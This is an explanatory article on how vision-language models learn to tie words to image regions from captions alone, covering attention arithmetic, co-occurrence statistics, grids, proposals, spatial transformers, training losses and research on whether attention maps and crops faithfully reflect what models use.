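# Grounding words in image regions without bounding boxes, and what it reveals about multimodal models

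## Tying words to image regions with only captions to learn from

Visual grounding is the task of finding the part of an image that a word or phrase refers to. Suppose a photograph of a brown dog on a lawn, with a leash on the dog and a bench behind it, has the caption "A dog on the grass". A person can point to the dog at once, but a computer has only a grid of coloured pixels and a string of five words, and nothing in either links "dog" to the brown pixels rather than the green ones.

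The obvious way to link words to image regions is to have people draw bounding boxes, which are rectangles around objects. A model trained on enough phrases with their boxes learns to predict boxes for new phrases. *Flickr30k Entities* (Plummer, Wang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a widely used dataset of this kind, built from 31,783 photographs with five captions each. Crowd workers drew boxes around the things the captions mention, and 275,775 boxes remained after the researchers merged duplicates. Each box took about 27 seconds on average, which comes to roughly 2,000 hours, not counting the time other workers spent checking whether each box was tight and whether any were missing. The work was also hard to do well. Automatic checks rejected 38% of the drawing jobs from workers the team had not vetted.

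Drawing boxes has since become faster. For *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), annotators clicked on the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points of an object, which took an average of 7.4 seconds a box, compared with 25.5 seconds for the older way of drawing. This weakens the argument that boxes take too long to draw when the list of categories is fixed, but it helps much less with language, where the list has no end. Plummer and colleagues counted 44,518 object categories in their captions, with an average of 6.2 objects in each, and many phrases appear in training only once or not at all.

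The alternative is weak supervision, which in visual grounding means training on images paired with captions that don't mark where anything is. In *Weakly-supervised Visual Grounding of Phrases with Linguistic Structures*, Xiao, Sigal and Lee (2017) used such pairs to train a network that produces a pixel mask for any phrase it is given.

### How a model weighs regions against a word

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text together and usually answers in text. It first turns both into vectors. A text token is a word or piece of a word as the model processes it. An image token is the vector that stands for one patch of the image, and a photograph typically becomes a grid of several hundred. (Other systems compare words with larger regions, including crops placed by a spatial transformer, a module that learns where to crop.)

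Attention is the operation that passes information between tokens. The token for "dog" produces one vector, called a query, and each image region produces another, called a key. Multiplying the query and a key element by element and adding up the products gives a score s for that region. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

weight of region i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … )

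Suppose the photograph has four regions and "dog" gets a score of 2 with the dog, 1 with the leash, and 0 with the grass and the bench. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The model uses these weights to average the contents of the four regions, then adds the result, which comes mostly from the dog's region, to the vector for "dog". An attention head does this calculation. A large model has many heads in each layer, and each head scores the regions differently.

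Laid over the photograph, the weights form a word-region map, which shows how strongly the word is tied to each location. These maps need careful reading because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 12, 11, 10 and 10 would give exactly the same weights as before. The weights also add up to 1 whatever the picture contains. In a photograph with no dog, scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 still put a weight of 0.48 on one region, so a bright spot may mean only that the other regions matched even worse.

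The model has to learn to give the dog's patch the highest score, because this arithmetic doesn't guarantee it. Under weak supervision, the model has only captions to learn from.

### Why captions can be enough

It is much easier to tell which image region the word "dog" refers to from a thousand captioned photographs than from one, because dogs keep appearing when the word does. An image network gives similar patches similar vectors, so it can detect that a kind of patch recurs before that kind of patch has been linked to a word.

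Suppose 100 of 1,000 images have "dog" in the caption. Dog-like patches appear in 95 of those 100. In the other five, the dog is hidden or the caption is about a hot dog. Dog-like patches also appear in 5 of the remaining 900 images, where the caption doesn't mention the animal. Grass appears in 60 of the 100 and in 300 of the 900.

| Kind of patch | Images with "dog" in caption (of 100) | Other images (of 900) | Chance given the word | Chance overall | Ratio |
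|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-like | 95 | 5 | 95% | 10% | 9.5 |
| Grass | 60 | 300 | 60% | 36% | 1.7 |

Knowing that the caption contains "dog" makes dog-like patches 9.5 times as likely and grass only 1.7 times as likely, even though grass is far more common across the whole collection.

*Unsupervised Textual Grounding* (Yeh, Do and Schwing, 2018) turned this reasoning into a method. For each pair of a word and a visual concept, such as "man" and "person", it tests whether the concept is more probable given the word than it is in general. In the invented example above, if the word "dog" and dog-like patches were unrelated, we would expect about 10 of the 100 images to contain such patches, with a standard deviation of 3. The example has 95, which is 28 standard deviations higher. For grass, we would expect 36 with a standard deviation of 4.8, and the example has 60, which is 5 standard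 deviations higher.

The word "dog" is linked to grass as well as to dogs, because dogs spend time on lawns. A test that checked only whether a word and a patch are related would accept both the dog and the grass. Comparing the strength of the links picks out the dog. Yeh and colleagues chose, among the concepts present in an image, the one whose link to the word was hardest to explain by chance.

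Most later systems learn from the same co-occurrence evidence, but through gradient descent instead of explicit counting. They train a network to tell matching captions from mismatched ones, and design it so that it can succeed only by using the regions. In *Align2Ground* (2019), the image representation used for matching depends on where the model has located the caption's phrases, so locating them badly makes the matching worse. *Contrastive Learning for Weakly Supervised Phrase Grounding* (2020) frames the goal as raising a lower bound on the mutual information between regions and words. Mutual information is an average of logarithms of ratios like those in the table, where 9.5 corresponds to about 3.2 bits and 1.7 to about 0.7.

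### What co-occurrence cannot separate

Now suppose that every dog in the collection wears a leash and that no leash appears without a dog. The leash's row in the table would be identical to the dog's, with values of 95, 5, 95%, 10% and 9.5. A million more such photographs would make both rows more precise, but the rows would still be identical. If a trained model marks the dog but not the leash, the cause must be something other than these pairings, perhaps the architecture or features the network learned earlier from other data.

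Adding ten pictures of a leash on a hook, with no dog in the image or the caption, would lower the leash's ratio from 9.5 to 8.7 and give the model something to learn from.

Perfect overlap is rare, but much weaker overlap also causes trouble. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) studied training on labels such as "duck" that apply to a whole image. They assumed that the learner had the exact probability of the label given each kind of patch, and proved that a cut-off on those probabilities recovers the duck's pixels if and only if every part of the duck predicts the label at least as well as every piece of background. Ducks' feet and water break this condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the images show ducks, that things that look like feet fill 1% of the patches in duck images and 0.5% in the others, and that water fills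 40% and 10%. A foot-like patch then gives a 67% chance of a duck and a water patch gives 80%, so any cut-off that keeps the feet also keeps the water. Choe and colleagues propose adding images of the background without the object, the same kind of remedy as for the leash. If water filled 40% of the patches in duckless images as well, a water patch would give only a 50% chance of a duck, and a cut-off could keep the feet and drop the water.

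Parts and wholes are harder to separate, since few photographs show a dog without its head. *Improving Weakly Supervised Visual Grounding by Contrastive Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "a running puppy", where the region of the dog and the region of its head tend to occur together, and the captions don't show which one the phrase means. During training, an object detector proposes names for regions, and the model learns to match them. But object detectors ordinarily learn from boxes. Yeh and colleagues also took some of their visual concepts from pre-trained detectors. "Without bounding boxes" therefore often means that nobody drew boxes for the phrases in question, although a separately trained component did learn from boxes for words like "dog" and "person". This is the first thing to check when comparing two weakly supervised systems.

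Sentence structure is a source of supervision that is easier to obtain. Xiao and colleagues parsed each caption and penalised the model for matching sibling phrases to the same pixels, so in "a man that is cutting sandwich" the man and the sandwich had to be matched to different regions. For "a dog on a leash", the penalty would push the model to match "dog" and "leash" to different regions, but it would not determine which word belongs to which region.

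On Flickr30k Entities, the best version of Yeh and colleagues' method located 36.9% of phrases correctly, against 22.0% for always returning the whole image. One version, for which they reported results by type, found 62% of people and 64% of animals but only 17% of clothing and 2.5% of body parts. Low scores for clothing and body parts are expected, since shirts and arms appear with people in nearly every photograph. But they are also small and therefore harder to locate, so co-occurrence is probably not the whole explanation. *MAF* (2020) later reached 61.4% accuracy with only captions as training annotation, though it too worked on objects that a detector had found.

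### The right object, and what the model used

Those percentages measure localisation accuracy, or how well a map agrees with human marks of where the object is. Computing it requires only the map and an annotated image, with no access to the model's internals. Faithfulness is how well the map shows what the model relied on for its output, whether or not a human would have looked in the same place. Because that is a claim about cause and effect, checking it requires an intervention, such as hiding the region and seeing whether the answer changes. It is easy to mistake accuracy for faithfulness because a map that closely matches the dog's location looks like an explanation.

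A map can highlight the right part of an image without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of animals to add a leg and asked five leading models of the time to count the legs. All five had counted correctly on a sample of unedited images. On five-legged mammals they were right 2.5% of the time, and across all the edited animals 94% of their answers were the textbook number. If adding a leg leaves the answer at four, the legs in the picture did not decide the answer. Vo and colleagues also mapped attention in an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and found that it fell on the right parts of the image while the answers were still wrong. A human grader would pass that map, but it would mislead anyone who took it to show where the number came from. The counting results and the attention map come from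 different models, since outsiders can't read attention weights in the five commercial ones.

Evidence from within a single model supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 of LLaVA-1.5's failures on questions about whether an object is present. In about 15% of them, the model's attention was tightly focused on the relevant object, such as a chair, but it answered "No" to "Is there a chair?" *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern at a larger scale. The deeper layers of several vision-language models put more attention on the regions that humans had marked as evidence than on the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong.

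When the map is good but the answer is wrong, the model may still have used the chair region and made its mistake afterwards. Liu and colleagues highlighted the attended regions in the image and asked again, which raised accuracy in all four model families they tried. The models could therefore have got more from those regions, but it is still unknown how much they had used the first time.

In the opposite case, a map is faithful to the model but marks the wrong thing. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.2 recognises a fire hydrant 96% of the time in a street scene and 83% of the time in unusual surroundings such as a warehouse. Given a street with no hydrant, the model reports one 7 times more often than it does for a random image without a hydrant. The paper measured answers and produced no maps, but a faithful map for one of these false reports would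 have to highlight the road or the kerb, because the image contains no hydrant. That map would score badly against human-drawn boxes, but it would be very useful for understanding the answer because it would show which part of the image led to it.

Some tests require both properties. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) counts an answer as well grounded only if it stays the same when the model is given only the relevant objects and changes when the model is given only the irrelevant ones. A model that still answers "hydrant" when given only the road fails the second condition, even if its maps look good on streets that have a hydrant.

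## Choosing the candidate regions: grids, proposals and spatial transformers

A model can tie "dog" only to regions it has vectors for, so the choice of regions limits what it can learn. Designers have mostly used three kinds: the fixed cells of a grid, region proposals (rectangles that a separate method produces before the model processes any words), and windows that the network learns to place with a spatial transformer.

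### Fixed cells and ready-made rectangles

A grid takes almost no extra computation, because an image network already produces one. Its layers turn a photograph into a coarse map of vectors, for example 14 by 14, and each vector can serve as a region. The cells cover the whole picture, so no object is left out, but their shape doesn't depend on what the picture shows. A dog that fills a third of the photograph is spread over some 65 cells, and no single cell contains all of it. A distant leash may fill only part of one cell, with grass in the rest. That cell's vector then mixes leash and grass, and a model that weights whole cells cannot separate them.

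Region proposals fit objects better than grid cells do. Edge Boxes, a common method, ranks rectangles by how many contours they wholly enclose, regardless of the caption. GroundeR, which Rohrbach and colleagues published in 2016, picks the rectangle that best lets a network reconstruct the phrase. If the proposal method produces no rectangle that fits the dog, the model can only pick the closest match, and more captions won't help. Proposals can also miss things without a clear outline. In *Areas of Attention for Image Captioning*, Pedersoli, Lucas and colleagues (2016) found that proposals captured elephants and a plane accurately but sometimes left no region for the field or the sky.

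### How a spatial transformer places a region

*Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) proposed a module that selects its own window. It learns to do this by gradient descent, which also trains the rest of the network.

First, a small localisation network takes as input the image, or the map of vectors computed from it, and outputs the parameters of a transformation. In the general case, six numbers define an affine transformation, which can shift, scale, rotate and skew. A simpler version with only a scale s and two shifts, t_x and t_y, is enough for cropping.

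Second, these numbers lay out a sampling grid. The output crop has a fixed number of points, spread evenly over a square whose coordinates run from −1 to 1 in both directions. Each point (x, y) of the crop takes its content from this position in the input, measured on the same scale:

x in the input = s · x + t_x

y in the input = s · y + t_y

With a scale of 0.5 and a shift of (0.4, −0.2), the corner (−1, −1) goes to (−0.5 + 0.4, −0.5 − 0.2) = (−0.1, −0.7), and (1, 1) goes to (0.9, 0.3). The window is half as wide and half as high as the input. If y runs down the page, the window covers the input from 45% to 95% of the way across and from 15% to 65% of the way down.

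Third, the module fills in the crop. The sample points rarely fall exactly on a cell, so it interpolates. Suppose the input map has 15 columns and 15 rows, numbered from 0 to 14. The centre of the crop lands at (0.4, −0.2), which is column 9.8 and row 5.6. Bilinear interpolation averages the four cells around that point and gives the nearer ones more weight. With invented values for one feature, the four cells might look like this:

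| | Column 9 | Column 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 5 | value 1, weight 0.08 | value 2, weight 0.32 |
| Row 6 | value 1, weight 0.12 | value 4, weight 0.48 |

The weighted sum is 2.76, and that number becomes the centre of the crop.

Interpolation makes the result change smoothly as the window moves. If the module copied the nearest cell instead, a tiny shift would usually change nothing, and training would have no slope to follow. With interpolation, moving the point a tenth of a column to the right raises the result from 2.76 to 2.98. If a higher value would have made the correct caption more probable, training adjusts t_x to move the window slightly to the right, without needing a label for where the window should have been.

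### Why training gets stuck

That slope comes entirely from the four cells in the table. Suppose column 2 holds the dog, with a value of 50. Its weight at column 9.8 is zero and stays zero for any small movement, so the dog has no effect on the slope. If the four nearby cells all show identical grass, the slope is also zero and gives no direction in which to move the point. If the grass gets slightly more dog-coloured towards the right, the window moves right, away from the dog.

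A crop has more than one point, which helps a little. With three by three points, the window in the example draws on 36 of the 225 cells. But its points are 3.5 cells apart, so it skips columns 8, 11 and 12 inside the window, and a leash in column 8 would contribute nothing.

In *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters by shifting the centre of a photograph and computing which way the gradient would move a spatial transformer that had to bring it back. With bilinear sampling, the direction was right only when the shift was fairly small, and it was poor in smooth, blurry areas even at full resolution. Their method takes eight random samples around each point, fits a plane to the values and uses the plane's slope as the gradient. On traffic signs, this cut the classifier's error from 15.3% to 10.9% with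 crops at an eighth of the original resolution, but only from 6.3% to 6.1% at full resolution. Spreading the samples wider lets the window reach its target from further away but makes its final position less exact.

A spatial transformer can learn to find a dog outside its starting window because its localisation network uses the same weights for every image. In some training images the starting window happens to overlap the dog, so the gradient is useful, and what the network learns there carries over to images where the dog is further away. This only works if such overlaps are common enough, which is why the starting values matter so much.

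Jaderberg and colleagues trained a network to classify 200 species of birds from species labels alone. They gave it two or four windows, each half the width and height of the picture, which together tiled the image at the start of training. To keep the localisation network stable, they trained it at a ten-thousandth of the normal learning rate. With two windows, one ended up on the head and the other on the body, although no annotator had marked either. The version with four windows classified 84.1% of the birds correctly, against 82.3% for the same kind of network without windows.

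In a second experiment, they trained the window without labels. They took 100 images that each contained the same handwritten digit somewhere on a black background, and trained the window so that crops from different images would resemble each other more than they resembled random crops. It found every digit when the background was empty, and 75% to 93% of them, depending on the digit, when the images also contained fragments of other digits. However, the network that measured resemblance had been trained on labelled digits, and these images are much simpler than a photograph of a dog in a park.

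### Areas of Attention: three kinds of region in one captioning model

Pedersoli and colleagues brought the spatial transformer to captions and compared it with the other two kinds of region inside the same model. The model writes a caption one word at a time. At each step it gives a score to every pair of a word and a region. The score adds up how well the word fits the sentence so far, how well the word fits the region's appearance, and how relevant the region is at this point in the sentence, along with a fixed preference for each word and each region. A softmax over all the pairs turns these scores into joint probabilities. Here is an invented case with two words and two regions:

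| | "dog" | "lawn" | Region total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog region | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Grass region | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Word total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The model predicts the next word from the bottom row, so "dog" has a probability of 0.6. It averages the regions' vectors, using the last column as weights, and passes the average to the next step. Training raises the probability of the word in the human caption. Since that probability is a sum over regions, the model can raise it by strengthening whichever pairing of the word with a region works across many images.

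The table contains two different maps. The last column gives the dog region a weight of 0.7 before the word is chosen. Given that the word is "dog", the region's weight is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Pedersoli and colleagues drew the first map in their illustrations. It shows which regions are used to predict the next word, whatever that word is, so strictly speaking it isn't a map for "dog".

The model places the spatial transformer's windows by starting with a three-by-three-cell box at each grid position and predicting an affine transformation for each box. If the transformations don't change the boxes, the result is an ordinary grid. Training from scratch could get stuck in poor solutions, so the researchers first trained a model on a grid and continued from there. But training can get stuck there too, because small changes to the boxes bring no improvement. The researchers therefore started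 the boxes at twice their original size.

They trained on about 80,000 photographs from the MSCOCO dataset, with five captions each. They scored the generated captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches several human ones. They kept the image network fixed at first, then fine-tuned it along with the rest.

| Regions | CIDEr, image network fixed | CIDEr, image network fine-tuned | Time per image |
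|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 87.1 | not reported |
| Grid | 87.4 | 92.6 | 6 ms |
| Object proposals | 89.0 | 93.7 | 352 ms |
| Spatial transformers | 91.1 | 93.8 | 18 ms |

With a fixed image network, the spatial transformers beat the grid by 3.7 points and the proposals by 2.1. After fine-tuning, those leads shrank to 1.2 and 0.1, possibly because fine-tuning lets the image network gather the information needed for a caption into the fixed cells, so the shape of the region matters less. The comparison is also imperfect because the spatial transformers had the advantage of starting from a trained grid model, and the proposals used a separate image network at higher resolution.

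Proposals are clearly the slowest method. They took 352 milliseconds, 320 of which went to finding the rectangles. The times are for 50 proposals and for 49 grid cells or windows, while the scores in the table use the best number of regions for each method, which was 1,000 proposals or 196 cells or windows. The proposals that scored 89.0 therefore probably took longer than 352 milliseconds.

Pedersoli and colleagues also checked whether the windows sit on the right objects, which better captions don't show. Using the human-drawn boxes of Flickr30k Entities, they measured how much of the attention for a word fell inside that word's box. They compared their model with an earlier captioning model whose training had included human marks of where to look. Both were trained on Flickr30k. On captions written by people, the earlier model scored 43.3% and theirs 40.2%. When each model generated its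 own captions, theirs scored 61.1% and the earlier one 57.9%. The first comparison is fairer because both models were tested on the same words, whereas a model that generates its own captions can mention only objects that are easy to find. Coming within about three points is still a good result for a model trained without location marks.

### MATN: from a window to a phrase

Areas of Attention spreads its weight over many windows. *Weakly Supervised Phrase Localization with Multi-Scale Anchored Transformer Network* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead predicts a single window for each phrase directly. Its network, MATN, turns a phrase such as "a small black dog" into a vector and compares it with every position of the image's feature map at several scales. From the scores it computes a horizontal scale, a vertical scale and two shifts, which define a rectangle of any proportions, anywhere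 in the picture.

MATN's training objective has three parts. A reconstruction loss, similar to GroundeR's, rewards a window from which a language network can reproduce the phrase, and penalises a window that also makes a different phrase from the same image likely. If the window for "a small black dog" also lets the network reproduce "the lawn", it is probably too large or in the wrong place. A triplet loss pulls the windows from images with similar phrases, such as "a black dog" and "a black and white dog", closer together in a feature space than randomly placed windows. An anchor term measures the squared distance between the four predicted numbers and those of the nearest region proposal.

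The anchor term uses only the nearest proposal because pulling towards several could leave the window between objects. Suppose one proposal is centred at −0.5, on the dog, and another at 0.5, on the bench, while the current prediction is at 0.1. Pulling towards both would move the window to 0, on the empty lawn between them. Pulling towards the nearest moves it to the bench, which is wrong for "dog" but is at least an object, and the other two losses can then penalise the mistake.

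Training failed to converge without the anchor term, and also when the researchers kept it but used only one of the other two losses. They attribute this to the clutter of natural images. The anchor term may also be needed because the slope of a squared distance grows with the distance, so the term still provides a strong gradient when the nearest object is far away, where bilinear sampling doesn't help. After training, MATN no longer needs proposals.

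On Flickr30k Entities, MATN located 33.1% of phrases correctly, compared with 28.9% for the best version of GroundeR. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the human-drawn one by more than half. MATN improved most on people (54.7% against 44.3%) and animals (58.2% against 46.9%). It remained weak on small things such as clothing (13.4%) and body parts (2.9%), and did worse than GroundeR on scenes, where the answer is often the whole picture. When the overlap threshold was raised to 75%, MATN scored 11.0% and GroundeR 7.4%, which supports the claim that moving a window freely gives a tighter fit than choosing from a list.

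The image networks in MATN and in that best version of GroundeR had both learned to detect objects from human-drawn boxes on another dataset, PASCAL, so the comparison between the two is fair. With an image network trained on whole-image labels instead, GroundeR scored only 24.7%. Training on the PASCAL boxes therefore raised GroundeR's score by 4.3 points, about as much as MATN's 4.2-point lead over that version.

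### What a drawn region guarantees

In Areas of Attention, at least, selecting a region doesn't mean that the model relies on it. If the model puts its window on the dog and then writes "dog", the word may not have come from the window.

One reason is that the caption-writing part of the model starts from a vector summarising the whole picture. If that vector encodes a dog, the model can write "dog" whichever region it selects. The first row of the table above is for a model given only this vector and no regions. It scored 78.9, or 87.1 after fine-tuning, compared with 91.1 and 93.8 with spatial transformers.

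The other reason is that each region's vector draws on far more of the image than the area in the drawing, as Pedersoli and colleagues point out. They used VGG16. In its last convolutional layer, neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, but each cell's vector depends on a square 196 pixels wide. On the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, that square covers 77% of the picture for a cell near the middle. The area drawn for a grid region is three cells, or 48 pixels, wide and covers 5%. Pixels far from the centre usually have less influence, but they still have some, and a dog just outside the drawn area could easily affect the vector.

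Networks built on attention have the same problem. *Learning to Look* (2026) used Qwen3-VL, a current VLM, to compare crops with full images, making sure that each patch in a crop had exactly the same pixels as the corresponding patch in the full image. The features still differed, because in the full image each patch had also exchanged information with patches outside the crop. Image tokens selected for a region after the encoder has run therefore also carry information from outside that region.

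In a strict bottleneck, the answer could come only from the region. The model would have to crop the region from the image before any encoding, and the part that answers could have no other view of the image, such as a summary vector or a thumbnail. The answer shouldn't be guessable from the question alone. The region would also have to stay small, because without a size limit it could cover the whole image.

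The window's position can also leak information, more subtly, because the network that places the window sees the whole picture. A choice among 100 positions can convey up to 6.6 bits, and a yes-or-no answer needs only one. If the placing network and the answering part are trained together, they could learn a code in which a window on the left means yes, whatever it contains. Withholding the coordinates from the answering part helps, and so does training that part separately on crops that another method placed.

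The bird classifier by Jaderberg and colleagues comes close to this. It cuts its windows from the pixels, encodes each one separately and classifies the bird from those crops alone. But it doesn't limit the total area the windows cover. Four windows of half the width and height can cover the whole picture, and they do at the start of training.

Even a perfect bottleneck would show only that the region was sufficient for the answer, not which part of the region mattered. If the window contains both the dog and its leash, the model could still have produced the word "dog" from the leash.

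### Why patch grids prevailed, and why cropping came back

Most current VLMs only divide the image into a regular grid of patches. The results of Pedersoli and colleagues may explain why. Better-shaped regions lost most of their advantage once the image network could adapt, and today's image encoders get far more training than theirs did. Attention also lets the model combine any set of patches, so it can assemble the outline of a dog from cells that don't fit it. A grid needs no slow proposal step and has no windows that can get stuck. It also covers the whole image, which matters for charts and documents, where the "object" may be a single number. This account is only plausible, since it extends one comparison on much older networks to current models.

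The drawback of a grid is its limited resolution. A small sign in a large photograph needs a fine grid, which requires many image tokens. In *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran DeepEyes, a VLM that can crop its own input, with at most 16,384 tokens for the full image and then with at most 1,024. Its accuracy on V*, a test of small details in large pictures, fell from 85.9% to 75.9%.

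This is why learned cropping has returned, now as an addition to the grid. *CropVLM* (2025) trains a small VLM to output one box for each question and image. It gives the crop and the full image to a separate VLM, and rewards the small VLM according to how well the separate one performs. This training uses no human-drawn boxes, though the small VLM could already produce rough boxes beforehand. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) measures in advance how much each candidate crop raises the probability of the correct answer. It uses those measurements to train a network to predict the centre, width and height of a useful crop, and whether to crop at all. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) gives the model a low-resolution overview and lets it request sharp crops.

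These methods avoid spatial transformers' dependence on the slope between neighbouring cells because they compare the outcomes of whole crops, which may lie on opposite sides of the picture. *Latent Particle World Models* (2026), which models how scenes change over time, still uses the spatial transformer's sampling step to cut out its patches. *From Coordinates to Candidate Regions* (2026) brings back candidate regions, adding them to a patch-based model that locates changes in satellite and aerial images.

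Cropping has drawbacks. *Q-Zoom* (2026) reports that a model can lose information about where a crop came from, which hurts its answers about the relative positions of objects. A simple rule may also choose poor crops. *InCue* (2026) tested ViCrop, which crops where the model's attention is strongest, and found a gain of only 1.0% at ViCrop's official settings. ViCrop became competitive after the researchers tuned the attention layer and crop size for each benchmark.

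A more serious problem is that nearly all these systems give the answering model the full image along with the crop, so the crop is no longer a bottleneck. When Zhao, Tan and colleagues replaced DeepEyes' crops with random noise, its accuracy on a reduced version of HR-Bench 8K, a test with very large images, went from 68.0% to 68.5%. Perfect crops, taken from human annotations, gave only 69.5%. Someone who saw DeepEyes zoom in on a sign and then read it correctly would therefore be wrong to conclude that the zoom had helped much.

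With the full image limited to 1,024 tokens, noise lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 59.5%. The researchers based their remedy on this result. They trained the model on full images just blurry enough to change its answer and took the crops from the sharp originals, so the crops contained information the model couldn't get elsewhere. But larger crops contain more detail and earn more reward, so the model's boxes kept growing. To stop this, the researchers added a second stage of training with a small number of human-drawn boxes.

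Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) report a similar finding in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*. When they replaced the crops with wrongly placed ones, the accuracy of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, another cropping model, barely changed. They propose a way to control crop size without any boxes. Their training rewards crops for being small and for being sufficient, meaning that a judge model can answer correctly from the crops alone. This is close to the test that a strict bottleneck would impose, but the model being trained still has the full image when it answers. The reward can therefore make the crops sufficient without making the model answer from them.

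Cropping the right area doesn't solve this either. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the first crop with one that either contained the object in question or didn't, then checked what the model wrote next. When the object was absent, DeepEyes still described it as present 98.8% of the time. CodeV, which had been explicitly rewarded during training for cropping the right area, described the object as absent in 87.9% of the crops that contained it.

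They suspect the training questions are the cause. When they repeated DeepEyes' training, its accuracy on V* without any cropping rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, so fewer questions required a crop. Meanwhile, the rate at which it falsely reported seeing the object rose from 51.7% to 100%. They then trained a model on questions that it answered better when given the correct crop, and updated the selection as the model improved. It judged correctly whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for DeepEyes. The training also rewarded answering without a crop when none was needed, so the choice of questions may not explain all of the improvement. The 94.5% figure measures whether the model's description matches the crop, so it is still unclear how much the final answer depends on the crop.

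## Choosing a training signal that needs only image-text pairs

Once a model has regions to choose from, it needs a training signal to learn which one matches "dog". Gradient descent adjusts the model to lower a single number, the loss. Under weak supervision, the loss comes from a task that can be scored using captions, such as rebuilding a phrase or telling a true caption from a false one. Good word-region maps are meant to help with that task, but the loss doesn't measure the maps directly. The model may instead learn a shortcut that lowers the loss without matching words to the right regions, and every objective below has such a shortcut.

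### Rebuilding the phrase from a region

Rohrbach, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding of Textual Phrases in Images by Reconstruction*, built GroundeR in two parts. The first turns the phrase into a vector, compares it with each of 100 region proposals and converts the scores into softmax weights. The second part receives only the weighted average of the regions' vectors and has to produce the phrase again, word by word:

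loss = −log P(phrase | weighted average of the regions)

After training, the researchers discard the second part and take the region with the largest weight as the answer.

The weakness is that language is predictable. The second part predicts each word from the region and from the words before it, so it can often guess a word without much help from the region. Here is an invented case for the phrase "brown dog":

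| Region with the weight | P("brown") | P("dog" after "brown") | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.81 |
| Grass | 0.02 | 0.30 | 5.12 |

Moving the weight from the grass to the dog lowers the loss by about 2.3. "Brown" accounts for 1.6 of this and "dog" for only 0.7, because "dog" is already a fair guess after "brown". If the network gave "dog" a probability of 0.6 after "brown" regardless of the region, the noun would contribute nothing to training the map.

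The first part also receives the phrase, so it could use regions as a code for phrases. It could put its weight on the grass whenever the phrase is "brown dog", and the second part could learn that grass means "brown dog". This stops working once other phrases, such as "the lawn", need the same region.

Reconstruction is the only loss in the version without boxes, so removing it to measure its effect would leave no training signal. But Rohrbach and colleagues also trained versions with human-drawn boxes, using a second loss that directly rewards weight on the correct proposal. With every box available, adding reconstruction to this second loss raised accuracy on Flickr30k Entities by less than a percentage point, from 41.6% to 42.4%, or from 47.8% to 48.4% with an image network that had learned object detection.

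Training with just 3.12% of the box annotations raised one version's score from 24.7% without boxes to 33.0%, and the other's from 28.9% to 42.3%. This closed about half of the gap to full annotation for the first version and over two-thirds for the second. The small number of boxes probably helped so much because several regions often allow a phrase to be reconstructed almost equally well, and a few examples are enough to show which kind of region is meant. Missing proposals were not the main problem, since a correct one was available for 77.9% of the phrases.

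### Telling true pairs from false ones

Contrastive training replaces rebuilding with a choice. Suppose the model gets the word "dog" and k pictures. One picture belongs to a caption containing the word, and the others are random. Write p(x) for how common a picture x is overall, and p(x | dog) for how common it is among pictures whose captions mention a dog. If picture i is the true one, the probability of drawing this particular set is p(xᵢ | dog) multiplied by p(x) for each of the others. Dividing by p(x) for every picture in the set leaves only the ratio rᵢ = p(xᵢ | dog) / p(xᵢ). By Bayes' rule, then:

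P(picture i is the true one) = rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k)

This is a softmax over the logarithms of the ratios. A model can therefore put its own scores s into a softmax and train on the following loss, known as InfoNCE:

loss = −log [ exp(s_true) / (exp(s_true) + exp(s_false 1) + exp(s_false 2) + …) ]

The loss is lowest when each score equals the logarithm of the ratio plus a constant. This ratio is the same kind as the 9.5 for dog-like patches and 1.7 for grass in the earlier table, but for whole pictures. Subtracting the average loss from log k gives a lower bound on the mutual information between words and pictures.

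Suppose the true pair scores 3 and two false pairs score 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, so the true pair's share is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. Adding a near miss that scores 2.5, with an exponential of 12.18, lowers the true pair's share to 0.56 and raises the loss to 0.58. Training pushes each false score down in proportion to its share, which is 0.34 for the near miss and 0.08 and 0.03 for the others. The near miss therefore gets about three-quarters of the total push, while false pairs that the model already scores low contribute very little.

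*Contrastive Learning for Weakly Supervised Phrase Grounding* uses the word-region map to compute the score. The score measures how well a word matches the attention-weighted average of up to 30 detected boxes, so if the weight for "dog" is on the grass, the model compares "dog" with grass. One loss contrasts the true picture with other pictures. A second loss keeps the picture and changes the caption, and the choice of false captions mattered a great deal for this loss.

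For a photograph of a dog on a leash with the true caption "A dog on the grass", a random false caption such as "Two men repair a boat" is easy to reject because almost any region counts against it. "A cat on the grass" differs from the true caption in only one word. The grass fits a dog and a cat about equally well, so a map that puts its weight there gives both words similar scores. To score "dog" clearly higher, the model has to move the weight to a region that fits "dog" better than "cat". That region could be the dog, but it could also be the leash, because few cats wear one. Swapping a word can therefore rule out background that both animals share, but not everything that goes with dogs.

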